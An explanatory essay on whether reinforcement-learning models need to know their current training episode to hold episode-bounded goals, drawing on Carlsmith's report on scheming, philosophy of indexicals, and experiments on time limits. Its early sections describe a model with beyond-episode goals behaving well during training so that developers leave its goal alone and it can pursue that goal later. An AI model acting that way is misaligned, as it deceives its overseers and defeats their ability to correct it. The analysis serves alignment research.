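# Knowing the current episode as a precondition for episode-bounded goals

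## What is an episode, and why might it matter whether a model knows about it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, and sooner or later receives a reward, a number that scores how well it has done. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random and, after many rounds, switches it on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. In the systems discussed here, the agent is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction to adjust each weight to raise the reward, and training repeats this adjustment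 many times.

Most training of this kind comes in separate rounds, or episodes. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an episodic task as one in which the interaction stops once the system reaches a terminal state, after which a new episode may start from a fresh initial state. The agent usually resets its internal state too, so it carries from one episode to the next only what training has written into the weights. It is also usually assumed that one episode does not affect how the environment behaves in the next, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on planning agents, includes this in the notion of an episode.

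Chess fits this neatly. One game is an episode, checkmate or a draw ends it, the result is the reward, and the pieces go back to their starting squares. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply normally make up a complete episode. A second network that predicts human preferences scores the reply as a whole, and the reply has no influence on which prompt comes next. (Developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer episode.)

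An episode can be a long coding task. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fix bugs in large codebases. One attempt can take tens to hundreds of tool calls, such as opening a file or running a program, and sometimes lasts hours. At the end, a test suite checks the result, and the agent gets a reward of one if it passes or zero if it fails. That single reward covers the whole attempt, so a wrong patch earns zero even after hours of correct setup.

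### Goals in a trained network

Training a neural network produces weights that scored well on a reward, but the reward is part of the training software, and nobody writes a goal into the network itself. Saying that the network has a goal means that its behaviour steers towards some outcome and would continue to do so in circumstances that training did not include. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider whether one can establish this by observing what the system does or by looking for the goal in its internal states. They find problems with both methods and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The debate over episodes still depends on some notion of a goal, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, assumes that the models in question are well understood as pursuing goals.

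A goal in this sense can differ from what the designers meant to reward. OpenAI cites an image classifier for pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray and ignored the features of the disease, yet looked competent on the training images. Similarly, training that scores only what happens within ten minutes can still produce a network that aims at something much later.

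### Two meanings of "episode"

In a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Carlsmith asks whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards. The answer depends partly on how far into the future a model's goals extend, so he defines "episode" and separates two ideas that the word often covers.

The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game or a conversation, at the end of which developers give reward and which they have decided to call an episode. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over whose consequences training directly pressures the model to optimize. To find it, take an action and ask how late its consequences can arrive and still change the gradients. If a training run lasted from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the answer cannot exceed six months, because no update responded to anything later.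 It may be far shorter. (Carlsmith means calendar time, though a model might well count in other units.)

Only consequences that have actually happened count toward the incentivized episode. Suppose that developers want a model to maximize their company's long-term profit, and reward it today for actions that look likely to do so. If their judgement is good enough, the highest-scoring model may be one that aims at long-term profit. Carlsmith still classes that aim as a *beyond-episode goal*, one that gives weight to consequences after the incentivized episode ends, because the later profits themselves never influenced an update. He says a precise definition would be tricky and does not attempt one.

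The intuitive and the incentivized episode often coincide, because developers tend to end an episode where they give the reward and reset the environment. But calling a period an episode doesn't make it the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines developers who call each day an episode, and an agent that each day either takes +1 reward for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

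Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already run an experiment much like this, with different payoffs. In each round an agent defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that choice and on its own choice in the round before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

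Defecting gives the agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever happened in the previous one, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithms to count only the current round's reward and checked whether cooperation appeared anyway.

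With a plain policy-gradient method, which makes each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it, agents almost never learned to cooperate. Carlsmith offers an explanation that he calls hazy. In his version of the dilemma, the agent on the second day chooses between rewards of 10 and 11, or between 0 and 1, depending on what the first day's agent did. Taking the extra point gives a higher reward in both cases, and the update gives no credit to the first day's choice that made 10 or 11 available. He is a little unsure about this, because if more surprising rewards cause larger updates, an unexpectedly good day might reinforce whatever habits the agent already had, including cooperation.

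Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, which in this experiment is the average of its past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents kept cooperating most of the time, and Carlsmith reproduces plots of two runs in which they did so in almost 90% of rounds. If both rows of the table came up equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its last action mostly gets rewards from two of the four cells, 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −½ for defecting after defecting, so its estimate for cooperating is higher.

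The effect was fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to plant a memory of one poorly rewarded defection in the agent and start it off as if it had just cooperated; without that preparation, every agent learned to defect. The agents were also tiny, and the policy-gradient agent had only one adjustable number. The experiment is mainly of historical interest and is weak evidence about today's language models, but it did show that an algorithm meant to ignore the future can end up favouring behaviour that is rewarded later.

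Selection among models can have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues also trained populations of agents in parallel, and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. When populations were large and replacements frequent, the agents often cooperated, even though each agent's own updates still ignored later rounds. Carlsmith thinks outer loops of this kind may influence models much less than gradients do. Still, identifying the incentivized episode of a particular training run requires examining the algorithm and probably running experiments.

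*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay by Alex Mallen published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines an episode by reward instead of time, as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. This set may not match one transcript, the continuous record of what a model reads and writes. For example, developers might train a model to look back over its work and confess to any cheating, and score the confession separately. The confession is then a new episode, even though it directly follows the work in the same transcript. Conversely, if work from several transcripts jointly determines a single reward, all of it forms one episode.

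In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a coding agent that can replace its history with a short summary and continue from there. The training software splits each attempt into segments wherever the agent does this, but a single pass-or-fail result determines the learning signal for all of them. An action in the last segment therefore belongs to the same episode as earlier actions whose full record the agent can no longer read.

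Liu and colleagues' system also blurs episode boundaries. It saves the machine's state after every turn, and when an attempt fails, it can start new ones from a point partway through. The same early work then belongs to several attempts, some of which may pass while others fail, so it is hard to say which single episode that work is in. For an ordinary attempt with one reward at the end, Mallen's definition and Carlsmith's incentivized episode agree.

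### The gold coins and the argument

Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes and rewarded for the number it has at the end. The model might learn the goal of getting coins in this episode. This goal is *episode-bounded*, meaning it gives no weight to what happens after the current incentivized episode. The model might instead learn the goal of getting coins over all time, which extends beyond the episode.

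During the ten minutes, a model with either goal would grab every coin in reach, and both can earn the same reward. The goals lead to different behavior only if the model gets a chance to trade coins now for coins later, for example by spending its ten minutes digging a mine that will produce coins tomorrow. A model that does this scores badly, and training pushes against whatever led it to dig. Where such chances are rare, which goal the model ends up with has to depend on something other than reward, such as which is simpler for the network to encode. Carlsmith draws a comparison with human evolution. Some people care about the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, even though evolution has run for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for those effects.

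Carlsmith describes several routes to a beyond-episode goal. On one of them, the model comes to want coins over all time when it "isn't even aware of the *existence* of other episodes". It lacks part of *situational awareness*, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model, how it is trained, and what situation it is now in. Carlsmith divides this information into two sorts. General information about the world includes how machine learning works, and a model can learn much of it from ordinary text. Self-locating information is about the model's own place in that world, including that it is this model, being trained at this laboratory, on this reward signal, during this period. Situational awareness comes in degrees, and a model may have much general information but little self-locating information.

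If a model's goal is to get coins over all time and it understands that it is in training, it may have reason to behave well only until training ends, so that its developers leave its goal alone and it can pursue that goal more freely later. A model gains nothing by waiting if its goal is to get coins only in the current episode, so some proposals for safer AI rely on training models to have goals that end with the episode.

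The objection to those proposals is that such a goal asks for knowledge the model does not yet have when its goals take shape. It consists of four premises, the fourth of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. An episode-bounded goal needs a representation of the current episode, something inside the model that picks out this episode as distinct from whatever comes after it.
2. That representation is part of situational awareness.
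3. A model's goals settle before situational awareness arrives. From then on, training improves what the model can do and no longer changes what it aims at.
4. So goals that form early will not be episode-bounded.

In the coin example, the argument is that the network comes to steer towards gold coins early in training, before it has any concept of an episode. Without that concept, it can't limit its goal to the current episode, so it acquires a desire for coins with no such limit. Later it learns that it is a model, that its activity comes in ten-minute episodes, and that it is in one of them now. By then its goal is fixed, and it uses the new knowledge to pursue that goal.

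The first two premises are about what goals and knowledge consist of, so researchers can study them directly with thought experiments and simple formal agents. The third is about the order of events in a training run, which researchers can investigate by examining copies of the model saved during the run.

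## What must a model represent in order to care only about the current episode?

According to the first premise of the objection, an episode-bounded goal needs a representation of the current episode. "Knowing the current episode" covers several pieces of knowledge, though, and a model could have some of them without the others. The coin collector with its ten-minute episodes might know:

1. that its activity comes in episodes at all;
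2. where an episode begins and ends;
3. how far through the episode it is;
4. that this episode is its own, and that there are others.

A model can know in general that its training comes in episodes without knowing whether each one lasts ten minutes or ten days. A model that also knows the boundaries knows that the environment resets after ten minutes and the count of coins starts again from zero.

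A model could know all of this without knowing how far into the episode it is. Knowledge of progress adds this information, which changes from minute to minute, such as "seven minutes gone, three to go". It is the same at that point in every episode, so a model can track it without any notion that other episodes exist. *Self-location* requires the model to represent other episodes and to identify one episode among them all as the one it is in. A model might have self-location but lack knowledge of progress if it knew that it was in one training episode among thousands but not how long the episode had been running.

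### The two goals as formulas

Let *c(t)* be the number of coins the model collects in minute *t*, counting from the start of the training run. The two goals are then:

All-time goal: Σ *c(t)*, summed over every minute *t*

Episode-bounded goal: Σ *c(t)*, summed over the minutes *t* in *e*(now)

Here *e* is a function that takes a minute and returns the episode containing it. With ten-minute episodes, *e*(3) is minutes 1 to 10, and *e*(14) is minutes 11 to 20. The function is the same on every run, so training could in principle store it in the weights. But "now" is the minute in which the model is choosing what to do, so no fixed number can replace it, and its value must be supplied on every run. The all-time sum doesn't need this value, because *t* ranges over every minute.

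Suppose that the model can spend part of episode 1 digging a mine, which yields coins in episode 2, or can spend all of it picking up coins:

| | Coins in episode 1 | Coins in episode 2 | Value under the all-time goal | Value under the bounded goal, during episode 1 | Value under the bounded goal, during episode 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dig the mine | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Only pick up coins | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

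The all-time goal favours the mine whichever episode the model is in. The bounded goal favours picking up coins during episode 1, but during episode 2 it favours having dug the mine. The weights, formula and facts about the coins are the same in both episodes. Two runs of the same bounded model can therefore aim for different outcomes, like two people who each want to be first in the queue.

### One set of weights, 10,000 episodes

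Suppose developers run one set of weights through 10,000 episodes, and a model that tries for coins gets 50 in each. (In real training the weights would change along the way, but that doesn't affect the point.) If the model's goal is to have coins in episode 4,017, which occupies minutes 40,161 to 40,170, it collects 50 coins in that episode. In the other 9,999, coins don't count toward its goal, so it has no reason to collect them unless it can save something up for episode 4,017. If it can't, it averages 0.005 coins per episode, and training pushes against the goal in almost every episode.

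Naming more episodes doesn't help. A model that wants coins in episodes 1 to 10,000 earns full reward in those episodes but has a beyond-episode goal. The weights could instead store 10,000 separate goals and activate the right one in each episode. But the model would then need some indication of which episode was running, so the gap in the formula would return, and the list would have no goal for episode 10,001.

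A description such as "the episode that starts beside the blue door" picks out a single episode only if no other episode starts there. In chess, the board looks the same at the first move of game 4,017 as at the first move of game 4,018.

The bounded goal that works in every episode is "coins in this episode". It is *indexical*, like "now" and "I", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. The weights hold one rule, and the episode it refers to depends on when the model runs. The philosopher John Perry calls this feature efficiency. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) observes that people all scratch their backs with the same movement, and each relieves a different itch. He finds it hard to imagine evolution, education or mass production without designs of this kind. Training one network over many episodes looks like another process that relies on them.

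So the goal has to behave like an indexical. The model may also need to contain an indexical representation, or impersonal facts and the right circumstances may be enough. This is a version of a question that philosophers have argued over for decades.

### Perry's shopper and Lewis's gods

The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail kept getting thicker. Eventually he realized that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He would express his new belief as "I am making a mess", and he argues that no belief without the "I" explains why he stopped.

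A belief that replaces "I" with a name or description doesn't by itself explain why Perry stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in this Safeway" has the same problem, and it might not even fit him. If he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both, the belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

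Another of Perry's examples concerns time, so it is closer to the problem of episodes. A professor who wants to be punctual knows that a meeting begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. Perry imagines that the professor has the sentence "My meeting starts now" written on his board and has believed for hours that it is true for him at noon. That belief gives him no reason to move when noon arrives. Similarly, if a model's goal is to collect coins between 12:00 and 12:10, the goal will lead it to act only if something registers that 12:00 has come.

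Perry's solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who realize they are making a mess are all in the same state, and each looks in his or her own cart, but each believes something about a different person. In a network, this would be a single internal state, produced by the same weights every time, that is about whichever episode it occurs in.

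Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, reached a similar conclusion by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis says each god lacks the ability to ascribe a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

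His insomniac is a more ordinary case. The man knows that he lies awake all through the night of 13–14 February 1978, but at 3:49 a.m. he doesn't know that it is 3:49. A model could likewise have a complete log of its training run, including the start of every episode and every coin, without representing where in the log it currently is.

Lewis extends the argument to desire, which matters here because the dispute is about goals. Each god might want the world to be exactly as it is without caring which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but it would not be about how the world goes. To handle such desires, Lewis replaces possible worlds with *centered worlds*, which are worlds with one position marked. Decision theory needs no other change, since the agent still gives every possibility a probability and a utility and chooses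 accordingly. In the table above, each row is one world, and the last two columns are that world with the marker in episode 1 and in episode 2. A bounded goal can assign different utilities to these two centered worlds, whereas the all-time goal assigns them the same utility.

Omniscient gods are an odd basis for a theory, and they aren't strictly necessary. According to *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022), examples based on ignorance tend to become strange because ordinary people nearly always know some description that fits only them, but examples based on differences in behaviour are common. When a bear attacks one of two hikers, both believe the same things about who is in danger, but one curls up and the other runs for help. Similarly, if A wants to lead and B wants to follow, they want the same outcome but will do different things.

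If Perry and Lewis are right, "coins in this episode" has no impersonal equivalent, and a model with that goal needs some state that locates it, though that state may be quite simple. Lewis discusses W. V. Quine's example of a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to get onto a roof. The world may contain many similar cats and roofs, and on Lewis's account the cat wants to be a cat safely on a roof. The cat can have this self-locating desire without thinking about all the other cats and picking itself out. By that standard, a model could want coins in this episode without knowing that there are 9,999 others. It also wouldn't need an inner word for "now". Perry complains in his 2022 paper that many readers thought he required such a word. He thinks that when someone sees a mug of beer in front of them, the perception is already about their own surroundings at that time.

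### Cappelen and Dever's denial

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that agents can act without any indexical beliefs or desires, and they give further examples in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017). Ruth Millikan had already argued against Perry in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990).

In Cappelen and Dever's central example, François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table, so he ducks. A follower of Perry would say that this explanation leaves out the belief "I am François". Cappelen and Dever consider the explanation complete. They oppose the claim that every possible action depends on an indexical attitude, so a single counterexample would be enough to refute it.

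Cappelen and Dever explain how such an action could come about with what they call an action inventory, the range of things an agent is able to do. The agent forms many intentions about what should happen, but only those that match something in its inventory lead to action. François can make François duck, so his intention that François duck takes effect, but he has no similar power over anyone else. They offer this as a proof of concept and don't claim that people generally work this way.

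Their robot, Robbie, is closer to a trained model. Robbie has a map of its surroundings in earth-centered coordinates, which it updates with cameras, microphones and GPS. One object on the map, labeled "R", is Robbie, but the map treats it like any other object. To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance and moves the arms. Once Robbie also has target maps that it tries to make the world match, Cappelen and Dever see no reason to deny that it acts, even though it doesn't know which object it is.

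A designer could do the same for episodes by giving the model a map of the training run, having the training software set a label E to the number of the current episode, and making the goal "coins in E". E's value has to change 10,000 times, so it has the same function as *e*(now), even though it looks like a name. Robbie's label is similar once the manufacturer sells a second robot with the same software, because "R" then stands for a different machine on each robot's map. Cappelen and Dever could accept this and answer that the wiring updates the label, so the updating need not be part of anything the robot believes.

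Some writers think philosophers often assume that action requires more representation than it does. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that a certain rate of change stays constant. The player's body has to be sensitive to that rate, but the player doesn't need beliefs about derivatives. In another example, an absent-minded executive never keeps track of where anything is, because his assistants fetch whatever he wants. Training software similarly delivers each of a model's actions to the episode that is running, so the model can't act in the wrong one.

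Cappelen and Dever give an example in which conditioning limits what an agent intends. Semiramis is a demigod who can bring about some things merely by intending them. She gets an electric shock whenever she intends something beyond her powers and ambrosia whenever she intends something within them, until she stops intending things she can't bring about. She doesn't need any belief about where her powers end. If gradient updates could act on a network similarly, they might produce a model that never tries for coins after the ten minutes, even though it has no representation of the ten minutes.

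Several philosophers have resisted the denial. According to the review of *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cappelen and Dever treat the two gods as another instance of Frege's puzzle. In the usual example, someone believes the morning star is a planet but doubts that the evening star is, although both are Venus. In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber reply that objective information can resolve the ordinary puzzle but not the gods' predicament. This seems right, because an astronomer can clear up the confusion about Venus, but the gods already know everything an astronomer could tell them.

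Resenha Crítica's review of *Interperspectival Content* describes Ludlow's objection, which concerns a god who has no perspective of its own and closes doors by thinking that they are closed. Suppose this god's universe contains only ten identical doors in a circle. No impersonal description singles out one door, so it is unclear how the god could intend to close that one. Episodes that start from the same state are rather like the doors. The difficulty is serious for a model that plans over a map of the whole run and has to find its own episode on it, but it doesn't arise for a model that only responds to its current input, because that model never has to choose among episodes.

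The Notre Dame reviewer raises a problem that bears more directly on bounded goals. People often deliberate between several actions already in their inventory, and the book doesn't discuss how they choose. The coin collector has such a choice when it can either dig a mine or pick up coins. It could do either in the current episode, so neither its abilities nor the training software determines which it does. That depends on whether its goal includes tomorrow's coins. Most of Cappelen and Dever's examples explain how an agent can act from its own position without representing that position, whereas an episode-bounded goal also needs a limit on which consequences matter. Semiramis comes closest to having such a limit, but hers is on what she tries to do. A model with a limit like hers might never dig a mine but still value the coins from a mine that someone else dug.

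Cappelen and Dever's argument therefore weakens the first premise without refuting it. It casts doubt on whether a bounded goal logically requires an indexical representation, but a network that learns such a goal may still have one in practice.

### Time left and other episodes

A model can make the right choices under a bounded goal with surprisingly little information about episodes. Suppose that minute 8 of 10 is beginning. No choice can alter the number of coins the model already has, so it only needs to compare how many it can expect in this minute and the two after it. More generally, let *r* be the number of minutes left, including the current one, and let *f(k)* be the number of coins the model expects to collect *k* minutes from now if it takes a given action. The best action under the bounded goal is the one with the highest total of

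*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*r* − 1).

The episode's number and the function *e* no longer appear. The model bases its predictions on what it currently observes, so it doesn't need to represent "now" separately. Besides these predictions and observations, it needs only *r*, a whole number from 1 to 10 that counts down the same way in every episode. Developers can put *r* directly into the input, as they do for some time-aware agents.

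The goal is bounded because the sum stops at *r*. The countdown alone wouldn't bound it, since a model that wanted coins over all time could read the same clock, see that it had three minutes left to act, and spend them on the mine.

A model needs much more to represent this episode as one among others. It needs the idea of a series of rounds, most of which are not happening now, and some idea of what connects them, such as the same weights running in all of them or a mine from one round producing coins in the next. It also needs to mark one round in the series as its own. Evidence for any of this is hard to get from within an episode. If the environment and the model's memory both reset after ten minutes, the model never observes a second episode, whereas it can have a clock in view the whole time. A language model may have learned about training episodes from text, but an agent that has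 only collected coins has no such source.

The objection's second premise is that representing the current episode is part of situational awareness. This is plausible if the representation includes knowledge of one's place among other episodes, which belongs with what Carlsmith calls self-locating information. It is much less plausible if the representation is only a countdown from ten.

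## Does doing well within an episode require knowing how much of it is left?

Whether doing well requires knowing how much of the episode is left depends on the task. If coins lie all around the collector, picking up the nearest one is the best choice in both minute 1 and minute 10, so knowing the time left doesn't help. But if there is also a pile of 20 coins three minutes' walk away, walking to it is worthwhile at the start of the episode and a waste with two minutes left, even if everything in view is the same. Reward pushes a model to track its place in the episode only when the best action depends on the time left.

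In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues work out what happens to agents that can't track how much time is left in an episode. They note that researchers in optimal control had long taken remaining time into account, but that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it, including in their popular benchmarks.

Suppose an episode lasts *T* steps and the agent has already taken *t* of them. The *time-limited return* is what the agent will still collect before the limit:

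*G* = *R*(*t* + 1) + *γR*(*t* + 2) + *γ*²*R*(*t* + 3) + …, ending with the reward at step *T*

The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The coin collector maximizes this sum with *γ* = 1 under its bounded goal. In its case, *T* − *t* is the number of minutes left, *r*.

The value of a state is the average return an agent can expect from it. Under a time limit, this depends on the remaining time as well as the state *s*, so Pardo and colleagues write it as *v*(*s*, *T* − *t*). An agent that can't see the remaining time can't distinguish states that differ only in the time left, a problem called *state-aliasing*. It has to use a single value, *v*(*s*), for all of them, even though their true values differ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph, defines these tasks as having a preset number of steps per episode,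 and both the rewards and the effects of actions can vary from one step to the next.

### The Last Moment problem

The simplest example in Pardo and colleagues' paper has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap. The agent can't leave, and every further step there costs 1. If the episode lasts five steps, the total depends only on when the agent jumps:

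| Agent jumps at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

With *r* steps left, jumping is worth 2 − *r*, which is positive only on the last step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to stay for four steps and then jump.

Now take an agent with no clock and no memory. State A looks the same at every step, so the agent must jump with the same probability *p* each time. Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the probability that it stays. It jumps at step 1 with probability *p*, at step 2 with probability *qp*, at step 3 with probability *q*²*p*, and so on. Its average total is therefore

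*p*(−3 − 2*q* − *q*² + *q*⁴),

where the *q*³ term has dropped out because jumping at step 4 earns 0. Since *q* is at most 1, *q*⁴ is never larger than *q*², and the bracket is never above −3. Any chance of jumping makes the average negative, so the agent can do no better than 0, which it gets by never jumping. If it jumps with probability 1/5 at each step, for example, it averages about −0.97 and hits the last step only 8% of the time.

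(Pardo and colleagues say that staying put is the best such an agent can do for any limit above one step. There is a small exception. With a limit of two steps, jumping with probability ½ each time averages ¼.)

### How a missing clock distorts learning

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the lack of a clock interferes with training. The agent starts in a random cell and has three steps. The reward is 50 for reaching one corner, 20 for reaching the opposite corner, -1 for each move and 0 for standing still. The best policy is to walk to the nearest goal if three steps are enough and otherwise to stay put. An agent can follow this policy without a clock, but Q-learning without a clock failed to find it. The agents it trained always set off for the nearest goal, however far away it was.

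The fault comes from *bootstrapping*, which means using the current estimate for the next state to update the estimate for this one. On an ordinary step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward plus *γ* times the estimated value of the next cell. On the last step there is no next cell, so it uses the reward alone. An agent with a clock keeps separate estimates for the two situations, but an agent without one applies both rules to the same cell, and the estimate settles at an average.

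A cell next to the larger goal gets a value of 49, which is correct. For cells further away, Pardo and colleagues calculate that the agent bootstraps two times out of three, which with their discount factor of 0.99 gives roughly

*v*(cell) = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × *v*(best neighbouring cell).

By this formula, cells two, three and four moves from the goal would have values of about 31, 20 and 12. The 12 is wrong, because no agent can make four moves in three steps. An agent that sets off from there loses 3 for its moves and gets no reward. Methods that wait for the actual total at the end of the episode avoid this error, but without a clock they still can't solve the Last Moment problem.

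The Queue of Cars is closer to an everyday decision. A car is stuck in slow traffic, nine slots from an exit, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the car gets there. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, while waiting succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, the agent should wait first and overtake only if the car hasn't moved, which succeeds 90% of the time. Overtaking at once, and again if the car hasn't moved, succeeds 88% of the time.

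Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to take more risks as it ran out. Without that input, agents settled on a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves that varied with the random seed.

Adding the same single number, the time remaining, to the agent's input improved PPO on several standard benchmarks in which an agent controls a simulated body. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, agents that could see the remaining time learned to leap forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The leap gains some distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued. Agents that couldn't see the remaining time didn't learn to do this.

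Even so, agents without a clock often do fairly well. The time limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or the discounting so strong that not knowing the time left has little effect. Sometimes an agent can infer the time from its observations. For instance, a robot that moves forward at a steady speed can tell how much time has passed from how far it has gone.

### Clocks that agents build for themselves

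If the time limit never changes, an agent doesn't need to be told how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is enough, and the agent can measure that from the start of the episode. In the Last Moment problem, for example, this only requires counting to five.

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, studied how networks time intervals. Two cues flashed on a screen between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart, and the agent then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries internal activity over from one step to the next, did this almost perfectly, even for intervals that were not in its training. Its activity rose steadily between the cues and then fell, returning to its starting level after the same amount of time.

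An agent with no memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first cue, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so the position of its gaze showed how much time had passed. This method wouldn't work in the Last Moment problem, because staying in A changes nothing that the agent can see.

Deverett and colleagues also gave the recurrent part random weights and left it untrained, and the agent learned just as well. Apparently the untrained part's activity already varied enough over time for the rest of the agent to read the interval from it.

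In a later experiment, described in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for marking every fourth frame of a video. Most of its memory units came to oscillate with a period of four frames, and it kept time even on a blank video. In one version, the agent's actions didn't affect its reward until a red frame appeared, and strong oscillations at the right frequency emerged only after that frame. A four-frame rhythm alone can't distinguish frame 3 of an episode from frame 19, because it is at the same point in both.

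These small networks had no knowledge of machine learning and learned to keep time from reward alone. So a model can learn its progress through an episode, one of the four pieces of knowledge distinguished earlier, long before it has anything like situational awareness. How early this happens depends on the task. In the Last Moment problem, timing affects reward from the first episode, whereas a robot that still falls over after 50 steps gets no information about a limit of 1,000. Pardo and colleagues saw signs of this on their benchmarks, where agents without a clock often did as well as agents with one at first and fell behind only once they were good enough to reach the limit regularly.

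### Policies that ignore the end

An agent can do as well as possible without tracking time if every step has the same chance of being the last. With a 1% chance at each step, it can expect another 100 steps, however long the episode has already lasted. An endless task with discounted rewards is mathematically equivalent to a task with this kind of random end, an old result that *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to the 1% chance.

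Developers also put time limits on tasks that have no natural end, because resetting the environment often gives the agent more varied experience. They then don't want the agent to treat the limit as a real ending. Pardo and colleagues' solution, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, changes what the algorithm does when time runs out. If the robot falls, the episode has really ended, and the algorithm uses the last reward alone. If the time limit stops the episode, it uses

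reward + *γ* × *v*(next state),

just as it would in the middle of an episode. The final state then counts for whatever the agent could be expected to earn from it if the episode continued.

With this change, Hopper agents trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A photo finish would score badly under this rule, because a robot about to fall has little expected future reward. In the gridworld, the agent learned to head for the 50-point corner from every cell, whether or not it could get there in three steps. Pardo and colleagues also trained a ball to push a cube to a series of targets, in 50-step episodes that usually allowed time for only one target. Over 1,000 steps, agents with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than those without it.

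Special handling of time limits doesn't always matter. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which draws on more than 250,000 experiments, found that it made no noticeable difference on five control tasks. This is probably because the limits were long, at 1,000 steps.

The Hopper result fits awkwardly with the idea of an incentivized episode. Carlsmith counts only consequences that have actually happened, so by his definition this episode can't extend past step 200. Yet training favours being upright at step 200 because of the reward an upright robot could get afterwards. The value estimate has the same role here as the developers' judgement in his example about long-term profit. If it makes sense to credit such a simple agent with a goal, hopping on indefinitely looks like a beyond-episode goal, which the agent acquired from short episodes through one term in the update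 rule.

### Countdowns for language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried similar inputs on agents built from language models, usually as a budget of turns, tool calls or tokens (word fragments). In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running tally of tool calls used and remaining. Without the tally, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question even when allowed 100, and got 12.6% of the questions right on a hard benchmark. With the tally, they got 12.8% right with a limit of 10 calls per tool.

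Language models seem poor at keeping this kind of count unaided. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated under time limits of four to six minutes and did better when each message stated the seconds remaining. If they could already track the time, the reminder should have made little difference.

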